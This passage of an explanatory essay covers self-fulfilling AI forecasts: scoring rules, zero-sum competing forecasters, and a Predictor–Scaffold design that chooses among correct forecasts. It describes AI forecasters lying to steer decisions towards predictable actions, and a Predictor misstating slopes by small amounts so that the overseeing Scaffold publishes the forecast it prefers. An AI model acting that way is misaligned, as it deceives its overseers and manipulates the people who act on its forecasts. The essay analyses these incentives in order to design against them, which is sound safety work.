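The error is therefore the slope multiplied by a number that depends on the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version with several outcomes. It implies that, with two outcomes and the quadratic rule, a score-maximising forecast misses by at most half the size of the slope. If the slope is always between −0.1 and 0.1, the forecast is within 5 percentage points of the resulting probability and within about 5.6 points of the fixed point.

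This is a practical reason to prefer weak responses, but it concerns the slope at the forecast the AI chooses, which may be far from the fixed point. To use the bound, a developer would need evidence that the curve is nearly flat everywhere, whereas the insensitivity criterion only requires it to be flat at the fixed point.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the quadratic rule. With two outcomes and straight-line responses, the worst errors matched the bound exactly for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, a forecast can miss by 25 points. The worst errors shrank at higher slopes because the response was closer to the diagonal, where every forecast is correct, and because forecasts could not go below 0 or above 1.

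A test with five outcomes used 1,000 random linear responses, and the computation finished within the time limit for 948 of them. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, about the same as moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. A quarter of the distances were above 0.138. The bound was much too pessimistic, exceeding the actual error by 0.404 on average. The strength of the response predicted the error only weakly, with a correlation of 0.31, and the location of the fixed point mattered more, so a developer who knew only the slopes would have had a poor idea of how misleading the forecasts were.

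### Scores that keep a forecaster honest

By the formula for the error, a scoring rule with a smaller g/g′ gives a smaller error. If g(p) = exp(Kp), the ratio is 1/K at every forecast, so a large enough K makes the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules like this to prove that, with two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, score-maximising forecasts can be made arbitrarily close to honest.

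But the penalty for a small mistake then varies enormously from one forecast to another. Suppose the slope may be as large as 1 and the developer wants errors of at most 1 point, which requires K = 100. A small mistake when the truth is 67% is then penalized about 24 million times as heavily as the same mistake when the truth is 50%. Training with this rule would do little to teach an AI to forecast probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect. The defect is much milder if the response is known to be weak. With slopes no larger than 0.1, K = 10 is enough, and the mistake at 67% is penalized only about five times as heavily.

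With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the outcome responds weakly to the forecast, the smallest error a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the limit on the slope of that response. A developer who wants more accuracy must find questions on which the AI has less influence, or stop rewarding the AI for the combined effect of the forecast and the outcome.

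Boeken and colleagues take the second course. The expected quadratic penalty has two parts:

(f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The expected penalty under a squared-error score has two parts. The first is the squared difference between the forecast and the event's probability, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Only the second gives the forecaster a reason to influence events, so the proposal is to penalize the first alone. An auditor can estimate it from n similar events that all received the same forecast p. If the event happened in a share s of them, the estimate is (s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1), which is correct on average even with two events.

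The penalty is zero at every fixed point, so the newspaper's AI would gain nothing by announcing that a run is certain, and it would have no reason to choose one forecast over another among 10%, 60% and 90%. Its incentive to find a fixed point precisely depends on the slope there. If the published forecast is 10 points above the fixed point, the expected penalty is 0.01 at a slope of zero but only 0.000025 at a slope of 0.95.

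Developers can also avoid the problem by training the AI as if its forecasts had no effect, using the stop-gradient method described earlier. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways an AI might still come to exploit its influence. It might search for the highest-scoring forecast, whether by design or because it learned to. Developers might keep the versions with the best records, including versions that made events easier to predict. An AI trained on historical data might behave differently once it is in use and can affect what happens.

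#### Competing forecasters

Hudson's own proposal is for decisions in which people ask what would happen under each available action and then choose one. Because the forecast influences the choice, the forecaster has a new reason to lie, which Hudson illustrates with an example from Othman and Sandholm. One action has a 50% chance of success and the other has 25%. An honest forecast leads the decision maker to choose the first. The forecaster's expected score is then −0.69 under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster instead claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses the second, the expected score rises to −0.56, and the lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries the first action.

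Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't generally be relied on to produce honest conditional forecasts, even when a forecast affects which action is chosen but not the chances of the outcomes under each action. The problem is therefore not specific to one rule.

Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and paying each the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. The decision maker acts on the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose that in the example one forecaster is honest and the other claims 20%. The decision maker chooses the first action because of the honest forecast, and the liar's expected payment is about −0.22. If both claimed 20%, each would have an expected payment of zero, and either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth about the first action. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards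 a predictable action, since predictability raises everyone's score equally.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

Hudson also ran experiments in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition influenced the choice towards actions that were easier to predict, which made them less accurate about the full set of actions. The decision maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training avoided both problems and reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. However, the main theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Hudson lists forecasters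 with different information as an open theoretical problem. It is important because someone who consults several forecasters usually hopes that they know different things.

### Who chooses among correct forecasts

A strictly proper scoring rule gives some fixed points higher expected scores than others. An honest forecaster's expected score is G(p), and because G is convex, it is highest at one end of any interval. The best-scoring fixed point is therefore always the lowest or the highest. A developer who doesn't want the AI to choose the fixed point needs another way to choose it.

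In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) assign the insensitivity rule to code outside the AI. In their design, Scientist AI, a Predictor learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data. Its training never rewards it for what happens after someone publishes a forecast. Separate code, the Scaffold, selects what to publish. For a candidate forecast q, it can query the Predictor for the probability of the event if the system published q. The candidate is consistent if this estimate is also q, which makes q a fixed point of the Predictor's estimated response function.

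If no candidate is consistent, the Scaffold can publish the one with approximately the smallest gap between q and the answer. If several are consistent, it must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues give as examples calibration on past data and a preference for the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. For the newspaper's bank, the second criterion would select 10%.

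The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with not publishing. Suppose the newspaper's bank would have a 20% risk of a run if nobody published anything. A forecast of 90% would raise the odds of a run from 1:4 to 9:1, a 36-fold increase, while a forecast of 10% would lower them.

#### Publishing a set

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, worries about any discretion that an AI might exercise when it picks a fixed point. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. There are three correct forecasts:

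| Forecast of success | Slope |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 1.17 |
| 90% | 0.79 |

If she receives no answer, her chance of success is 40%. None of the three forecasts has a slope within a tolerance of 0.1. Ranking them by slope would select 10%, the forecast that harms her most.

Heitzig would have the AI publish a set of probabilities. Readers may narrow the set down and act on only part of it, so Heitzig requires it to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from readers acting on any part, including no part at all. Several sets may qualify, but there is always a smallest one. This follows from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which here requires only that a larger set has more parts for readers to act on. The rule fixes in advance which set the AI publishes, leaving it no choice.

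We can find the smallest set step by step. If the founder gets no answer, her chance is 40%, so 40% belongs to the set. If she reads 40%, her chance falls to 31%, so 31% belongs too. The next value is 27%, and the values continue down towards 10%. In Heitzig's example, readers also dislike ambiguity, and a wide range pulls the outcome back towards 40%. The smallest set then contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because a process that starts at 40% never reaches them.

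Heitzig also proposes an even-handed version, the smallest such set that includes the no-forecast baseline and every correct single forecast. For the founder, this set is the range from 10% to 90%. If she reads that range, her actual chance of success is about 41%.

Publishing the range avoids favouring one future over another, but it doesn't make the outcome insensitive to small changes in the forecast. Heitzig's formula implies that raising both ends of the founder's range by one point would raise her chance of success by about 0.6 points. The range also tells her little, and the AI would need more knowledge to find it than to find a single forecast, because it would have to predict how people would react to each of 5,151 ranges with whole-percentage ends, rather than to each of 101 whole-percentage forecasts.

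### A slope test as the tie-break

Insensitivity could be another of the Scaffold's explicit criteria. Bengio and colleagues don't list it among their examples, and the procedure below illustrates how it could work in their design.

1. The Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely the event would be after each forecast from 0% to 100%, in steps fine enough to show where the response curve crosses the diagonal.
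2. At each crossing p*, it estimates the slope as [f(p* + δ) − f(p* − δ)]/(2δ), with a distance δ that the developers fixed in advance.
3. It publishes the forecast if exactly one crossing has a slope between −ε and ε.
4. Otherwise it publishes no forecast.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the rule gives these results for examples from earlier sections:

| Event | Correct forecasts (slopes) | Result |
|---|---|---|
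| Return of a comet | its actual probability (0) | publish |
| Run on the newspaper's bank | 10% (0.4), 60% (1.225), 90% (0.64) | abstain |
| Success of the founder's startup | 10% (0.49), 80% (1.17), 90% (0.79) | abstain |
| Run on the bank with the S-shaped curve | 0.7% (0.07), 50% (2.5), 99.3% (0.07) | abstain, because two pass |
| Run on the same bank with a tenth of depositors insured | 0.6% (0.06), 54% (2.2), 88% (0.19) | publish 0.6% |

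The rule settles a choice between several correct forecasts only in the last row. In the other rows, it allows forecasts that people can't influence and blocks most of the cases that need a tie-break. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether to publish a forecast than for choosing among correct ones.

Abstaining also has consequences. The founder's chance of success is 40% without a forecast, higher than after a forecast of 10% and lower than after one of 90%. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a forecast is the cautious option and say that cases where silence is itself risky need separate analysis. A bank may be such a case, because if depositors know that the newspaper stays silent when a bank is vulnerable to a self-fulfilling panic, the newspaper's silence could start one.

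#### Discretion left to the Predictor

The Scaffold applies a fixed rule, so the Predictor doesn't choose which forecast to publish. But the Predictor supplies the estimates that decide the result, and very small changes in them may be enough to change it. Suppose the Scaffold measures the slope at the newspaper's 10% forecast with δ at 1 point. The Predictor should answer that forecasts of 9% and 11% lead to risks of about 9.6% and 10.4%. If it answered 9.9% and 10.1%, each wrong by about 0.3 points, the slope would appear to be 0.1 and the forecast would pass. With δ at 5 points, each answer would have to be wrong by about 1.5 points to produce the same slope.

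Bengio and colleagues argue that their training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, because serious harm would require either many coordinated errors or very large ones. Two errors of 0.3 points are too few and too small to meet either condition, so the argument gives little assurance about a tie-break that depends on such fine differences, whether the errors are deliberate or accidental. With a larger δ, small errors are less likely to change the result, but the measured slope is then an average over a wider range.

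A Predictor that did maximise its score would have an incentive to influence which forecast the Scaffold publishes. The candidate forecasts would play the role of the actions in Hudson's example. By misstating the slope at one candidate, the Predictor could get the Scaffold to publish another that made the event more predictable, and nobody would see what the rejected forecast would have led to. Having Predictors compete for zero-sum scores might remove this incentive, provided they had much the same information.

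Developers would also have discretion, because they would set ε and δ. They could write both down before the Predictor received any question. Heitzig's rule requires fewer such decisions, since developers would only have to decide in advance what kinds of sets the AI may report.

#### Slopes at forecasts nobody publishes

For any one event, people see only the outcome that follows the published forecast. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to unpublished reports as an open question, and accurate estimates matter even more for a slope test than for a tie-break based on harm. The tie-break can often tolerate an error of a point or two, since the newspaper's correct forecasts are 30 or more points apart. A slope is a small difference divided by a small distance, so small errors matter more. If each of the two estimates may be off by 1 point and δ is 5 points, the slope may be off by 0.2,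 which is twice the tolerance.

Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out. For example, if the Predictor thinks a bank's loans are weaker than they are, it may overestimate the risk after every forecast by about the same amount and still get the slope right. Errors about how depositors respond to the number itself don't cancel, and those are what the test is meant to measure.

Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the Predictor's training data. They also require the Predictor to apply the same causal laws to the future as to the past. This would help if depositors react to a published risk as people did in the artificial situations. Developers could check by publishing slightly different forecasts for many similar events, but for forecasts near 50% this could take hundreds of thousands of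 events. A cautious Scaffold could request a range of plausible slopes and publish only if the whole range were within the tolerance, but it would then abstain even more often.

#### Harmful outcomes that pass

The slope test compares a forecast only with forecasts close to it. In the bank example with the S-shaped curve, the forecast of a near-certain run passes because the depositors who panicked would also have panicked if the forecast had been a few points lower. The harm comes from publishing an alarming forecast instead of a much lower one, or none.

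The Scaffold's harm check includes one of those larger comparisons. If that bank would have had a 20% risk of a run without a forecast, publishing 99.3% would raise the odds of a run more than 500-fold, so the Scaffold would withhold that forecast. Only the calm forecast would then remain, as a result of the harm check rather than the slopes, which are equal.

Both tests allow an accurate forecast that a comet will hit an empty desert, since it has a slope of zero and adds nothing to the risk. But they can disagree about forecasts of bad events that people can prevent. A forecast that a disease will spread may have a steep negative slope because people act on it and stay well. That response makes the forecast worth publishing, but it also makes the forecast fail the slope test. The harm check would allow it because publishing it lowers the risk. A developer who applied both tests strictly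 would reject many of the most useful warnings.

### Forecasts designed to avoid influence

Conditional and counterfactual forecasts are meant to remove the forecast's influence before anyone has to choose between fixed points. A conditional forecast for the founder might give her chance of success if investors provide the money she needs, and her chance if they don't. As in the epidemic example, each number would have a slope of zero if the forecast affected the outcome only through the investors' decision. But in Heitzig's example the forecast also affects how hard people work, so the AI would have to give the chances for each level of effort as well. When the AI can list everything people might do in response, this approach handles strong influence better than a slope test, because it produces a forecast in cases where the slope test would produce none.

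A counterfactual forecast gives the probability that an event would have if nobody read the forecast or if the forecast had no effect. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Armstrong and O'Rorke for the idea of having an AI predict worlds that it can't influence. A counterfactual forecast has one correct answer even when there are several fixed points, so no rule is needed to choose among them. People can check the answer only when nobody has acted on it.

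Heitzig objects that the premise is false as soon as someone reads the answer. The founder's counterfactual forecast is 40%, but once she and her investors read it as a forecast of what will happen, her chance falls to 31%. If they understood that 40% described a world without the forecast, they might react differently, and the AI would have to predict that reaction separately.

An insensitive fixed point solves this problem only if the flat part of the curve extends as far as the counterfactual forecast. For the bank with the S-shaped curve, a calm forecast of 0.7% passes the slope test. But if the risk without a forecast is 20% and the newspaper publishes that number, depositors who believe it will bring the risk down to about 5%.
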